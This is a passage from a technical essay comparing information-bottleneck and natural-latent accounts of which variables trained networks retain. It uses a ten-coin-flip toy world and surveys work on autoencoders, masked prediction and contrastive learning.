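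In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with the original activation function, tanh, whose output always lies between −1 and 1, and got the same result. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, the information about the input only rose.

Their explanation is that tanh units saturate. As the weights grow during training, most activations move close to −1 or 1 and fall into the two end bins. The binned value of a single unit then carries only about 1 bit, even though the exact activations still differ from one input to the next. In a network with continuous inputs and no noise, the true mutual information between a layer and the input is generally infinite, so any finite figure depends on the bins or noise the experimenter adds. Saxe and colleagues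 also found comparable compression when they computed each step from the entire training set, which removes the randomness that was supposed to cause the compression. Some networks that did not compress still generalised well.

One of their results fits the sufficiency account better. When only some input dimensions mattered to the task, the network's hidden layers lost information about the irrelevant dimensions. This happened while the network was fitting the labels, not in a separate later phase, and the total information about the input could rise throughout. The total is therefore a poor guide to whether a network keeps a particular variable. A network could lose R while the total rises, or keep R while it discards speckle. The experiment did not address copying, though, because the irrelevant information was in its own input dimensions and not spread across many patches.

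The dispute is still open, but the original evidence now looks much weaker. Some work still uses the two-phase picture, including *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025). *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) also tries to save it. That paper accepts that the compression in the tanh networks was not genuine, but reports compression phases for five activation functions under a redefined objective. A probe may still be able to find R after compression in that sense.

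*Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) considers many of the earlier measurements unreliable, even on whether a compression phase exists. It studies networks whose activations take discrete values, so mutual information is finite without artificial bins, and concludes that compression does not necessarily indicate better generalisation. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) argues that the inconsistent findings undermine the bottleneck as a causal explanation of generalisation. Scale is also a problem. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) mentions an estimator for image networks that did not work at the width of standard architectures. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) applies the idea of training as compression to large language models, which the original experiments did not cover.

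None of this work establishes that ordinary training reliably produces a minimal representation.

### The minimality assumption

There is a simple reason why a low loss can't establish it either. Divide a network into a representation $h$ and a head $c$, the part that computes the output from $h$. Now add any function $q$ of the input to the representation and let the head ignore it:

$$h^q(x) = (h(x), q(x)), \qquad c^q(u,v) = c(u)$$

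The new network gives the same output as the old one on every input, so its loss is the same on any data, but its representation also contains $q(x)$. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) shows that we therefore cannot infer from how well a network predicts whether its representation is minimal, or whether it has any other property that such an addition can change. In the toy world, $h$ could be S and $q$ could be R.

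The argument doesn't apply if the head gives a different output for every value of the representation, because the head then discards no information. This is trivially true when the representation is the output layer itself. A perfect dot detector's output depends only on S, whatever the hidden layers contain, so finding no tint in the output layer is not evidence for the sufficiency account.

The account predicts that the hidden layers drop R only if we also assume that trained networks discard information their objective doesn't require. This *minimality assumption* is the counterpart of the carry-over assumption in the redundancy account. The two accounts have compatible theorems but make different assumptions about how networks learn. Several reasons could support the minimality assumption, some stronger than others.

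Width alone doesn't limit how much information a layer can carry, although a narrow layer is the most obvious constraint. A single unit could output 0 or 0.1 when there is no dot and 1 or 1.1 when there is one, with the extra 0.1 marking a reddish image. The head can detect the dot with a threshold at 0.5, and the unit still stores both bits. Adding noise to the activations does impose a limit. Noise larger than 0.1 hides the tint, and if the unit's range is fixed, widening the gap for the tint narrows the gap for the dot. In a wide layer, though, noise gives no such reason to drop R, because a spare unit can carry it without disturbing S. Width does seem to matter in practice, since Sevetlidis found that narrow layers kept less unneeded information than wide ones.

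If the head gives a unit zero weight, the loss has no gradient for the connections feeding that unit. Plain gradient descent leaves those connections at their random starting values, so the unit keeps whatever information about the tint it had before training. *Weight decay*, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, shrinks them a little at every step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.0005, they fall to about 0.7% of their original size after 100,000 steps. This makes R very faint, but if there is no noise, a probe that rescales its inputs could still read it. So weight decay may remove R completely at the optimum and yet leave it decodable in any network we train.

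The remaining possibility is that gradient descent itself is biased toward minimal solutions among the many with equally low loss. The diffusion that Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed would have been such a bias, but the results without random batches count against it. The tendency of networks to lose irrelevant information during fitting is more promising, but we don't know whether they would also lose a variable that is present in every patch. The assumption of such a bias is probably the weakest part of the account, and the part the toy world is best suited to test.

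With the minimality assumption, the account predicts that R will be harder to decode from the later hidden layers than it was before training. Its strict form predicts that a probe will do no better than chance. It would be unreasonable to expect this of the first layer, which can do little to separate the dot from everything else. Even Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby report that their first hidden layer, which had as many units as inputs, kept essentially all the information about the input.

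The number of copies should not affect what the network needs. Whether two patches carry the tint or sixty-four, the images still fall into the same two groups, and the minimal sufficient statistic is still S. How quickly or completely training removes R could depend on the number of copies, but the definition of sufficiency gives no reason to expect more copies to protect R.

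## Building the toy world and computing both predictions

We can decide between the two accounts only by training a network, but an experimenter should know exactly what each one predicts before doing so. It helps to work out the predictions in a world small enough to calculate by hand, and ten coin flips are enough to build one.

### Ten coin flips

Flip a fair coin for R, another for S, and eight more for the noise bits $N_1,\dots,N_8$. Then arrange the results into eight observables and a target:

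$$X_1 = (R, N_1, S), \qquad X_i = (R, N_i)\ \text{ for } i = 2,\dots,8, \qquad Y = S$$

This is the tinted image with eight patches and one bit of speckle in each. The network receives 17 binary digits. Eight of them are copies of R, so only 1,024 of the 131,072 possible strings occur, and those 1,024 are equally likely.

The joint entropy is therefore 10 bits. The first observable has an entropy of 3 bits and the other seven have 2 bits each, which adds up to 17. The difference between the two figures is the *total correlation*:

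$$TC = \sum_i H(X_i) - H(X_1,\dots,X_8) = 17 - 10 = 7 \text{ bits}$$

As in the tinted image, $H(R \mid X_i) = 0$ for all $i$, and $H(S \mid X_i) = 1$ for every $i$ except 1. For the target, $I(S;Y) = 1$, while $I(R;Y)$ and $I(R;Y \mid S)$ are both 0.

The post *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* has a quick way to score any candidate latent Λ that we can compute from the input. Add up the information Λ shares with each observable. Then

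$$\text{mediation error} = TC + H(\Lambda) - \sum_i I(X_i;\Lambda)$$

$$\text{sum of redundancy errors} = nH(\Lambda) - \sum_i I(X_i;\Lambda)$$

For a given entropy, the latent with the largest sum has the smallest errors of both kinds. With these formulas we can put the two predictions in one table (all figures in bits):

| Candidate | Entropy | Information summed over observables | Mediation error | Sum of redundancy errors | Information about Y |
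|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| $N_3$ | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| S | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R and S | 2 | 9 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Whole input | 10 | 17 | 0 | 63 | 1 |

R is the only candidate with no error of either kind, so it is the natural latent. S has the lowest entropy of the three candidates that hold the full bit about Y, so it is the minimal sufficient statistic. The rows for S and $N_3$ are identical except in the last column, so the quantities used by the redundancy account don't distinguish the needed latent from a noise bit.

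We can also find R without guessing it first. Wentworth and Lorell proposed redrawing all the observables at once, each from its distribution given the others, and conjectured that the result is an approximate natural latent whenever one exists. Here the other seven observables determine the copy of R in $X_3$ but not $N_3$, so the redrawn $X_3$ has the old R and a new noise bit. The redrawn $X_1$ also has a new S. The old and new inputs therefore share only R. This check is useful in a more complicated world, where the experimenter may have planted more shared information than intended.

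### Redundancy among inputs and redundancy about a target

Information theorists also use the word "redundancy" in a different sense, in which this world has no redundancy at all. *Partial information decomposition*, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, divides the information that several sources give about a target. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, explain it with two letters. If both letters contain the same message, the information is redundant. If one contains an encrypted message and the other the key, the information is *synergistic*, because neither letter is any use without the other. Information that only one source provides is *unique*. For two sources,

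$$I(X_1;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Uniq}_1, \qquad I(X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Uniq}_2$$

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Uniq}_1 + \text{Uniq}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

Total correlation involves only the inputs. Harder, Salge and Polani (2012) stress in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* that redundant information in this second sense is always about the outcome of a third variable.

The two senses of redundancy differ widely in the toy world. $X_2$ has no information about Y, so it can't share any with $X_1$. The redundancy about Y is therefore 0 bits, and the whole bit is unique to $X_1$, even though the inputs have 7 bits of total correlation. If the target is R instead, the redundancy between the same two observables is 1 bit.

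These three equations do not define redundancy by themselves, because they contain four unknown parts. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 proposed approaches, with no consensus on which is best, and some of the properties people want from a measure contradict each other. The choice matters little in the toy world, because any measure that satisfies Williams and Beer's basic axioms gives zero redundancy here. Those axioms require redundancy to be non-negative and no greater than the information in either source.

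The disagreement would matter if the target were a copy of the inputs. With $N_1$ and $N_2$ as the sources and the pair $(N_1, N_2)$ as the target, Williams and Beer's original measure gives 1 bit of redundancy, even though the two noise bits are independent. Harder and colleagues thought this was plainly wrong and proposed that the redundancy about a copied pair should equal the mutual information between its members, which is 0 bits for the noise and 1 bit for $X_1$ and $X_2$. Under that rule, redundancy about the inputs has the meaning used in the redundancy account.

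The choice of label can also create redundancy. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) separates *source redundancy*, which comes from correlations between the sources, from *mechanistic redundancy*, which comes from the rule that maps sources to target. If Y were 1 only when $N_1$ and $N_2$ were both 1, each noise bit alone would give 0.31 bits about Y. The noise bits are independent, so any redundancy between them would come from the labelling rule. R is copied in the input whatever the label is, so its redundancy is source redundancy, the kind this experiment is about.

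### The partition can change the verdict

So far S has shared an observable with a copy of R. Suppose we move S into its own observable, $X_9 = S$, and leave the other eight with a copy of R and a noise bit each. R now fails strong redundancy, since $H(R \mid X_9) = 1$. Any variable that we can read from $X_9$ alone and from $X_1$ alone must be a constant, because $X_9$ and $X_1$ are independent. A constant leaves all 7 bits of correlation unexplained, so the nine observables have no exact natural latent. R still passes weak redundancy, because at least seven copies remain whichever observable we remove.

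The odd thing is that the data have not changed. The network receives the same 17 digits and the same label. If every unit in its first layer is connected to every digit, training will go exactly as before, but the strong form of the redundancy account has gone from predicting R to predicting nothing in particular. Other divisions give still other answers:

| Observables | Exact natural latent, strong redundancy | Exact natural latent, weak redundancy |
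|---|---|---|
| Eight, with S inside $X_1$ | R | R |
| Nine, with S on its own | None | R |
| The original eight and the label | None | R and S |
| The whole input and the label | S | S |

The last row has only two observables, the complete 17-digit input and Y. We can read S from either, and the two are independent once we know S, so S is the natural latent. R doesn't qualify because we can't read it from Y. Under this partition the two accounts make the same predictions, so no experiment on this world could distinguish them. Someone who found that a network had dropped R could then claim, after the fact, that the redundancy account had predicted it.

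Even that agreement requires noiseless labels. If the experimenter flips 10% of the labels at random, S is still the minimal sufficient statistic, but the input and the label no longer have an exact natural latent, for the same reason that the noisy coins had none.

An experimenter therefore has to fix the partition in advance and give a reason for it. It seems better to keep S beside a copy of R, as in the basic world, so that the strong condition holds over the whole input. The experimenter could instead apply the theory to only the eight observables that contain R, since R is an exact natural latent over them. Wentworth and Lorell allow this, because the observables in their theorem needn't be everything an agent sees, but leaving out inconvenient observables makes the theory harder to refute.

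A reader's comment on Wentworth and Lorell's post on the mathematics raises the same problem. The reader imagines taking one doughnut from each of three boxes. All the boxes have the same ratio of big to small doughnuts, but only two have the same ratio of vanilla to chocolate. The reader asks whether the correlation in flavour means that there is no natural latent. Another reader suggests splitting each doughnut into a size variable and a flavour variable and looking only at the sizes, but concedes that with this much freedom one could find a suitable split for almost any set of variables, even unrelated ones. A more principled answer in the same discussion is that the world comes already divided into small regions of space and time. This works quite well for image patches but doesn't help with a list of 17 digits, where the only non-arbitrary division is the one the architecture imposes.

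A condition between strong and weak redundancy might make the verdict less fragile. In the nine-observable world, any two observables are enough to find R, which is far more redundancy than the weak condition requires. Wentworth and Lorell have looked for an intermediate condition because we can't recognise a dog from one atom, but could still recognise it after removing many atoms, not just one. The obvious version, that most small subsets of observables should reveal the latent, has a problem with coded information. Let $a$ be a random whole number from 0 to 10, and let observable $i$ hold $a + iR$, counted modulo 11. One observable reveals nothing about R, but any two reveal it, since they match if R = 0 and differ if R = 1. R is therefore easy to recover but still a poor mediator, because the observables all depend on $a$ as well.

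### Noisy copies, and why grouping helps

Exact copies are unrealistic, and with them a probe that recovers R perfectly doesn't show whether the network combined all eight copies or passed one along. To distinguish these cases, we give each copy an independent 10% chance of flipping. One copy then identifies R 90% of the time, while a majority vote over all eight, with ties broken at random, is right 99.7% of the time. A probe that scores well above 90% must be using several copies.

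R remains an exact mediator because the flips are independent, but it is now only approximately redundant. A single observable leaves $H(R \mid X_i) = 0.47$ bits of uncertainty about R, nearly half the original amount.

Now treat three observables as one block. Their copies all agree 73% of the time, and then there's hardly any doubt about R (0.015 bits). In the other 27% of cases they split two to one. The two opposing copies cancel, which leaves the evidence of a single copy and 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The average is

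$$0.73 \times 0.015 + 0.27 \times 0.47 \approx 0.14 \text{ bits}$$

The same calculation works for blocks of other sizes:

| Copies in the block | Uncertainty about R (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 0.014 |
| 8 | 0.008 |

The row for seven copies also gives the weak redundancy error, because seven copies remain when we leave out one observable. So at this noise level, R is an excellent weak natural latent but a bad strong one.

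Grouping matters because the theorem's guarantee includes two redundancy errors. If we use two single observables, an exact mediator might still leave 0.94 bits of uncertainty about R, which is almost no guarantee for a 1-bit variable. If we instead use the first four observables and the last four, this drops to 0.16 bits.

The way the observables are grouped can change which latent scores best. We can compare R with a constant by adding each one's mediation and redundancy errors. With eight separate observables, the constant's total error is 3.26 bits, which is the total correlation of the noisy copies, and R's is 3.75 bits, so the constant is better. With the observables grouped into two halves, the constant's total is 0.85 bits and R's is 0.16 bits, so R is better, even though the network's input hasn't changed. A claim that a noisy latent is or isn't natural therefore means little unless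 it comes with the grouping and the way of combining errors.

*Alfred Harwood's Shortform* describes the same kind of switch for pairs of observables. A latent can copy one observable, which gives a score equal to the uncertainty that remains about that observable given the other, or it can be a constant, which gives a score equal to the information the two observables share. Lower scores are better. In a numerical search over one family of distributions, the score of the best deterministic latent closely followed the lower of these two. Two of our noisy copies of R disagree 18% of the time, so copying one scores 0.68 bits and the constant scores 0.32. Copying scores better only if the chance of a flip is below about 6%. At the 10% noise level, single observables are therefore too unreliable for the redundancy account to make a firm prediction, and the experimenter should either group them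 or reduce the noise.

The measure of error also needs care. With noise, R is no longer a function of the input, and one might want to replace it with a stand-in sampled from one observable. Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, proved that each of the stand-in's errors is at most five times the sum of the original errors. The proof uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Gillen and Harwood showed that the earlier attempt to prove a similar result with Kullback–Leibler was invalid, so a bound in one measure can't simply be carried over to the other.

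### Four conditions from two labels

A trained network might still hold R because R is copied, or because networks are slow to discard anything. To tell these explanations apart, we need variables that differ from R in one respect at a time. A hidden variable can be copied or appear once, and it can be relevant or irrelevant to the label, which gives four conditions.

Two training runs cover all four. The inputs stay exactly as they are, and only the label changes:

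| | Label is S | Label is R |
|---|---|---|
| R (copied) | Irrelevant: redundancy account predicts it stays, sufficiency account that it goes | Relevant: both predict it stays |
| S (single) | Relevant: both predict it stays | Irrelevant: both predict it goes |

The accounts disagree in one cell only, where "goes" is the strict form of the sufficiency account's prediction.

We need the other three cells to interpret the contested one. If R survives training on S, but S survives training on R just as well, copying had nothing to do with it and neither account explains the result. If R survives and S doesn't, copying is the likely reason. If a probe can't find R even when R is the label, something is wrong with the network or the probe. Both runs use the same inputs, so one untrained network is the baseline for both. The noise bits provide another check within each run because each appears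 only once and is irrelevant to both labels. $N_1$ is especially useful because it is in the same observable as S.

Liang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Factorized Contrastive Learning*, classify information along the same two lines, shared or unique and relevant or irrelevant, and provide formulas for measuring it. Call the first four observables A and the last four B:

| Quantity | Formula | Label is S | Label is R |
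|---|---|---|---|
| Shared and relevant | $I(A;B) - I(A;B \mid Y)$ | 0 | 1 |
| Shared but irrelevant | $I(A;B \mid Y)$ | 1 | 0 |
| Unique to A and relevant | $I(A;Y \mid B)$ | 1 | 0 |

An experimenter can calculate these from the finished dataset to check that the labels work as intended. The first formula is reliable only for simple labels like these. If Y recorded whether two independent bits differed, the formula would give −1, because it subtracts synergy from redundancy. Harder and colleagues criticize its use as a measure of redundancy for the same reason.

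Liang and colleagues also built a synthetic world that could be adapted for this purpose. They drew three random 50-dimensional vectors, one shared by both observables and one private to each, and made each observable by applying a fixed transformation to the shared vector and its own private one. The label was a noisy nonlinear function of the vectors in varying proportions. When the label depends only on private information, the setup is close to the toy world, but with two observables instead of eight.

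Real data would have many cases between "copied everywhere" and "present once". *RePercENT* (Rizou, Frossard and Thanou, 2026) defines a separate latent for every non-empty subset of the observables, containing the information shared by exactly those observables. Eight observables have 255 such subsets. The toy world uses nine of them: the full set for R and the eight single-observable subsets for the noise, with S in the same subset as $N_1$. Once the basic result is clear, a natural next step would be to add a latent shared by two or four observables.

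### Mistakes that would spoil the test

The easiest mistake is to let R predict the label by accident. If the experimenter draws training examples at random, the share in which R matches Y will typically differ from 50% by about five percentage points with 100 examples and 1.6 points with 1,000. A network can use even a weak correlation to lower its training loss, and then R is no longer useless. Including equal numbers of the four combinations of R and S in both the training and the test data prevents this. A network might also memorise the answers when there are only 1,024 distinct inputs, so it's worth giving each observable more noise. Four noise bits per observable raise the joint entropy to 34 bits, or about 17 billion inputs, and leave the total correlation at 7 bits.

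This error can be harder to spot when the copies are noisy. Suppose drawing the dot slightly dims the tint, so that copies flip more often when S = 1. R is still independent of Y, but how much the copies disagree now predicts Y, so a network can use the tint to improve its predictions.

A harder problem is that some variables are easier for networks to extract than others. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks on 32 binary inputs to compute two independent features, each with its own output. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for much more of the variance in the last hidden layer. A linear probe could read the easy feature from an untrained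 network with at least 98% accuracy. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance but didn't close it. *Representation biases* (2025) suggests that part of the remaining gap arises because hard features can be encoded in more than one way, whereas the natural encodings of a linear feature are all equivalent up to a linear transformation.

In the toy world R has an advantage of this kind from the start. If each digit is coded as −1 or 1 and all 17 are fed into a layer with random weights, the eight copies of R together account on average for 8/17, or 47%, of the variance in a unit's input, while S accounts for 6%. A network may keep R just because of this larger share. To correct for this, the experimenter can multiply each copy by $1/\sqrt{8}$, or about 0.35, which brings R and S to 10% each. Rescaling a digit does not change what it reveals, so every entropy stays the same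 and R remains the exact natural latent. If the network keeps R in the original world but loses it in the rescaled one, it kept R because of R's total strength, not the number of places R appears in.

The experimenter can also change how hard R is to read without affecting the information quantities, by replacing each pair $(R, N_i)$ with $(N_i, N_i \oplus R)$, where ⊕ gives 1 if the two digits differ and 0 if they match. Each observable still determines R, but recovering R now requires comparing its two digits, because neither digit alone correlates with R. The same coding works for S, with $N_1 \oplus S$ in place of S. That gives four versions of the world, with R plain or coded and S plain or coded, and each account makes the same predictions in all four. If the outcome changes from one version to another, ease of extraction is at least partly responsible for it.

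Finally, S may leak out of the first observable. In an image, the dot might overlap the edge of its patch, or the software might rescale every image by its average brightness, so that the dot slightly darkens all the other patches. If each of the other seven observables allows a guess about S that is right 60% of the time, independently of the rest, each one holds only 0.03 bits of information about S, but a majority vote among them is right 71% of the time. S is then partly a copied latent, R is no longer an exact mediator, and the contrast between the two variables is weaker than intended. To check for leaks, one can train a separate classifier to predict S from $X_2$ to $X_8$ alone, which should do no better than chance.

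## Training without labels: predicting, contrasting and reconstructing the input

Many of the networks that researchers examine for abstractions are trained without labels. They learn by predicting one part of the input from another, by matching two versions of the same item, or by reproducing the whole input. These networks are mostly unsuitable for testing the two accounts, because without a label the training target has to come from the input, and R is copied throughout the input.

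The table shows how much a network can reduce its loss in the world of ten coin flips by keeping each latent:

| Objective | Gain from keeping R | Gain from keeping S |
|---|---|---|
| Predict $X_2$ from $X_1$ | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Match the first four observables with the last four | about 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Reconstruct the input, with a separate score for each observable | 8 bits | 1 bit |
| Reconstruct the input, with one joint score | 1 bit | 1 bit |
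| Predict the label, Y = S | 0 bits | 1 bit |

R is useless only in the last row, so that is the only row where the accounts disagree about it.

### Predicting one observable from another

Suppose a network sees $X_1 = (R, N_1, S)$ and must predict $X_2 = (R, N_2)$. Nothing in $X_1$ helps predict $N_2$, so $P(X_2 \mid X_1)$ depends only on R. The inputs therefore fall into two groups, one for each value of R, which makes R the minimal sufficient statistic as well as the natural latent. Both accounts predict that the network will keep R, and neither gives a reason to expect it to keep S. Finding R after this kind of training would not favour either account.

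In *masked prediction*, we hide parts of each input and train the network to fill them in. Whichever observables we hide, the visible ones are informative about them only through R. Hiding whole observables is safer than hiding single digits. If R is coded as $(N_i, N_i \oplus R)$ and we hide only $N_3$, a network that has found R from the other observables can work out $N_3$ from the digit beside it, so the noise becomes worth keeping too.

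In *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers* (Ferry, Ching and Kawai, 2023), small transformers learned to fill in hidden squares on 8 × 8 or 10 × 10 boards. Each board had objects placed on a background of one repeated symbol. The objects came from a fixed set of ten, and each was made of nine symbols. The same symbol could belong to several objects, so a single square often didn't reveal which object it was part of. In the middle of the network, the representations of squares from the same object moved close together. Altering these representations changed the network's answers, so the network was using them. But knowing the object helps to fill in its missing squares, and we would expect this result under both accounts.

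A variable can affect the whole input and still be unnecessary for masked prediction. *Self-Supervised Dynamical System Representations for Physiological Time-Series* (2025) models a recording as the output of a system with fixed parameters and a changing state. If the mask hides a stretch of the recording, the smallest set of latents linking the hidden and visible parts contains only the states at the edges of the gap. The parameters are in that set only when the mask hides an entire sample. The choice of mask therefore matters here much as the choice of partition does.

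Some methods train the network to predict its own representation of the hidden part of the input instead of the raw content. The network then doesn't strictly need R, because its representations partly determine the target. If it drops R from its representation of every observable, the target no longer contains R, and the loss is no higher.

Kakati (2026), in *Shared Is Not Enough*, tested one such method, I-JEPA, on simulated images with known hidden variables. Each image showed several overlapping patterns. The two views in a training pair had the same pattern shapes but separate sampling noise. The predictor was half as wide and half as deep as the encoder, the part of the network that produces the representation. I-JEPA's median probe score for shape was about 40% of the score for SimCLR, a method that matches views. With a predictor as wide as the encoder, I-JEPA scored higher than SimCLR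 for all six random seeds.

So a variable that both views share can become hard to read, depending on a design choice that neither account mentions. Every trained encoder also scored below the median for untrained ones, whichever method Kakati used. Training may have removed the shape information or only made it harder for the probe to find. This result covers one variable in one simulator, with small encoders, but it is a reason not to assume that a network will keep R whenever its objective rewards R.

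### Reconstructing the whole input

An *autoencoder* passes its input through a hidden layer, usually a narrow one, and learns to reproduce the input from that layer. The simplest has one linear hidden unit that uses the same weights for encoding and decoding. Minimising its squared error is equivalent to principal component analysis, so the unit's weights point in the direction in which the data vary most (Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová, 2026, *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*).

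To find that direction in the toy world, code each of the 17 digits as −1 or 1, so that each has a variance of 1. A unit that reads R can spread its weight equally over the eight copies. Its weights are then $1/\sqrt 8$ each, and the variance of its output is

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{8}\tfrac{1}{\sqrt 8}R\Big) = \mathrm{Var}(\sqrt 8\,R) = 8$$

A unit that reads S must put all its weight on a single digit, so its output has a variance of 1, the same as for a noise digit. The total variance is 17. Keeping S would reduce the squared error only to 16, so the autoencoder keeps R, which reduces it to 9.

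A second unit would gain nothing more from R. S and the eight noise digits tie at 1, so S has no advantage over any of them. If the second unit's direction is random among these nine, it captures on average a ninth of the variance of S. The layer needs ten units to be certain of holding S.

This result depends on variance rather than redundancy, so it doesn't support the redundancy account. If we rescale the copies of R by $1/\sqrt 8$, as before, the variance along R falls to 1 and all ten variables tie. If we instead leave the copies unscaled and multiply one noise digit by 3, that digit has a variance of 9 and the unit keeps it instead of R. R is the exact natural latent in all three cases.

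Masking removes this dependence on the variance of single digits. Medina Moreira and colleagues compare how strongly the two kinds of training favour a direction $r$, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs:

$$\text{unmasked: } r^{\top}\Sigma\, r \qquad\qquad \text{masked: } \rho(1-\rho)\, r^{\top}(\Sigma - \mathrm{diag}\,\Sigma)\, r$$

Here ρ is the fraction of digits hidden. The diagonal of Σ, which holds the variance of each digit, drops out because a hidden digit can't help predict itself. Apart from the common factor, the masked reward in the toy world is 7 for R and 0 for S and every noise digit. Tripling a noise digit leaves its reward at 0. Multiplying each copy of R by $1/\sqrt 8$ reduces the reward for R to 7/8, but R is still the only variable with a positive reward.

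They also prove a more general version, for data in which every coordinate has a weak trace of one shared latent plus its own noise. When the noise is suitably uneven, a masked linear autoencoder recovers the latent once there are enough examples per coordinate, while an unmasked one fails at any fixed number of examples per coordinate. If the noise is equally strong everywhere, their analysis predicts no difference between the two. Drawing new masks for each example during training, instead of reusing one, also reduced the number of examples needed.

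Squared error is not the only way to score a reconstruction. Suppose the hidden layer can hold only one bit, Λ, and the decoder gives each observable its own probability distribution. The best achievable cross-entropy is

$$\sum_i H(X_i \mid \Lambda) = \sum_i H(X_i) - \sum_i I(X_i;\Lambda)$$

The reconstruction loss of a one-bit autoencoder is lowest when the information its bit shares with each observable, summed over the observables, is highest. For latents of a given entropy, the same sum identifies the natural latent. The autoencoder therefore selects R almost by definition, because R reduces the loss by 8 of the 17 bits and S reduces it by 1.

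The result changes if the decoder predicts the observables in sequence, using those it has already produced. R can be read from $X_1$, so the decoder doesn't need the hidden layer to supply it for later observables. Without information from the layer, the loss is then the joint entropy, 10 bits, and encoding either R or S in the layer reduces it by one bit. The preference for the copied latent disappears, although the data and the width of the layer are the same.

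A wide autoencoder can't separate the accounts either, because its target is the whole input. The minimal sufficient statistic is therefore also the whole input, including R.

### Matching two views of the same item

*Contrastive learning* trains a network to recognise which inputs belong together. The experimenter makes two *views* of each item, such as two crops of a photograph or a photograph and its caption. The network must pick out the partner of one view from K candidates. The usual loss, InfoNCE, is

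$$L = -\mathbb{E}\,\log\frac{e^{s(z_1,z_2)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s(z_1,z_2^{(j)})/\tau}}$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the network's outputs for a true pair, the sum runs over all the candidates, and $s$ is a similarity score, usually the cosine of the angle between two outputs. The temperature τ controls how much the most similar candidates matter. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, use the known result that the views must share at least $\log K - L$ of information. A low loss is therefore possible only if the views have plenty in common.

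In the toy world, the two views are the first four observables (A) and the last four (B). They share only R, which is 1 bit. With 256 candidates, random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. Using R rules out about half the candidates, which lowers the loss to about 7 bits. Using S would rule out none, because B contains no information about S. *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations* (2026) proves in general that the mutual information between two views equals the entropy of their shared factor if each view consists of that factor and an independent private one.

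Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, calculate what this costs if someone later uses the representation for another task. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the views, T the later task, and $z_{\min}$ the minimal representation of $v_1$ that is sufficient for $v_2$. Their first theorem states that

$$I(v_1;T) = I(z_{\min};T) + I(v_1;T \mid v_2)$$

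The minimal representation keeps only what $v_1$ shares with $v_2$, so it loses exactly the information about the task that $v_1$ has and $v_2$ lacks. If the later task is to report S, view A has 1 bit about it and view B has none. The last term is then 1 bit, so $I(z_{\min};T)$ is 0 and the representation has lost all of S.

The theorem applies only if the representation is minimal, and neither a low contrastive loss nor a low classification loss guarantees that. Wang and colleagues argue that contrastive training produces a nearly minimal representation, because everything it learns about one view comes from the other. As evidence, they report that penalizing information the views don't share barely changed accuracy on CIFAR-10, raising it from 85.8% to at most 86.2%. This is weak evidence, because the penalties may have removed little of that information. Longer training also reduced accuracy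 on other datasets, which is more persuasive because it fits a gradual loss of unshared information.

The synthetic data of Liang and colleagues, which have one shared vector and a private vector for each view, allow a more direct check. They trained networks by several methods and estimated how many bits each representation held about these vectors. SimCLR kept about 12 bits of the shared vector and about 4 bits of the private one. This mostly fits what both accounts predict, but the training did not reward keeping the 4 private bits. They did not include an untrained network for comparison, so these bits could be left over from the random starting weights.

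Work on *multimodal* learning, which combines sources such as images and text, now commonly treats the loss of private information as a basic limitation. *UrbanFusion* (2025), which learns representations of places in cities, describes contrastive losses as capturing mainly redundant information. The survey *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) attributes the problem to an assumption behind many earlier methods, that both sources contain everything relevant to later tasks. This assumption is false for S, which is needed but appears in only one source.

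### When one shared variable crowds out another

Contrastive training can also lose a variable that both views contain. Researchers call this *feature suppression*. Chen, Luo and Li (2020) demonstrated it with planted features in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, and some of their images closely resemble the toy world.

In one experiment, a handwritten digit was pasted in nine fixed places on each ImageNet photograph before the image was cropped and recoloured to make two views. As the number of different digit images in the training set increased, the representation became better for recognising digits and much worse for recognising the object in the photograph. The pasted digits barely affected training on object labels.

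In another experiment, they added extra channels containing one random integer, repeated at every position and identical in both views. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the network ignore the picture completely. A variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstruction, was affected much less when they added such bits to images of handwritten digits.

In these results, both variables were shared between the views, but one was much easier to extract than the other. The results don't show a network learning a copied latent in place of a needed one that appears only once, because the object class was itself shared between the views and an object usually covers a good part of a photograph.

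A third experiment involved no copying at all. Each image had two digits on a blank canvas, one always 20 pixels wide and the other between 20 and 80. Chen and colleagues report the accuracy of a linear probe for the small digit:

| Training | Both digits 20 pixels wide | Other digit 80 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7% | 20.3% |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | 97.8% | 39.9% |
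| On labels | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| None | 16.5% | 16.5% |

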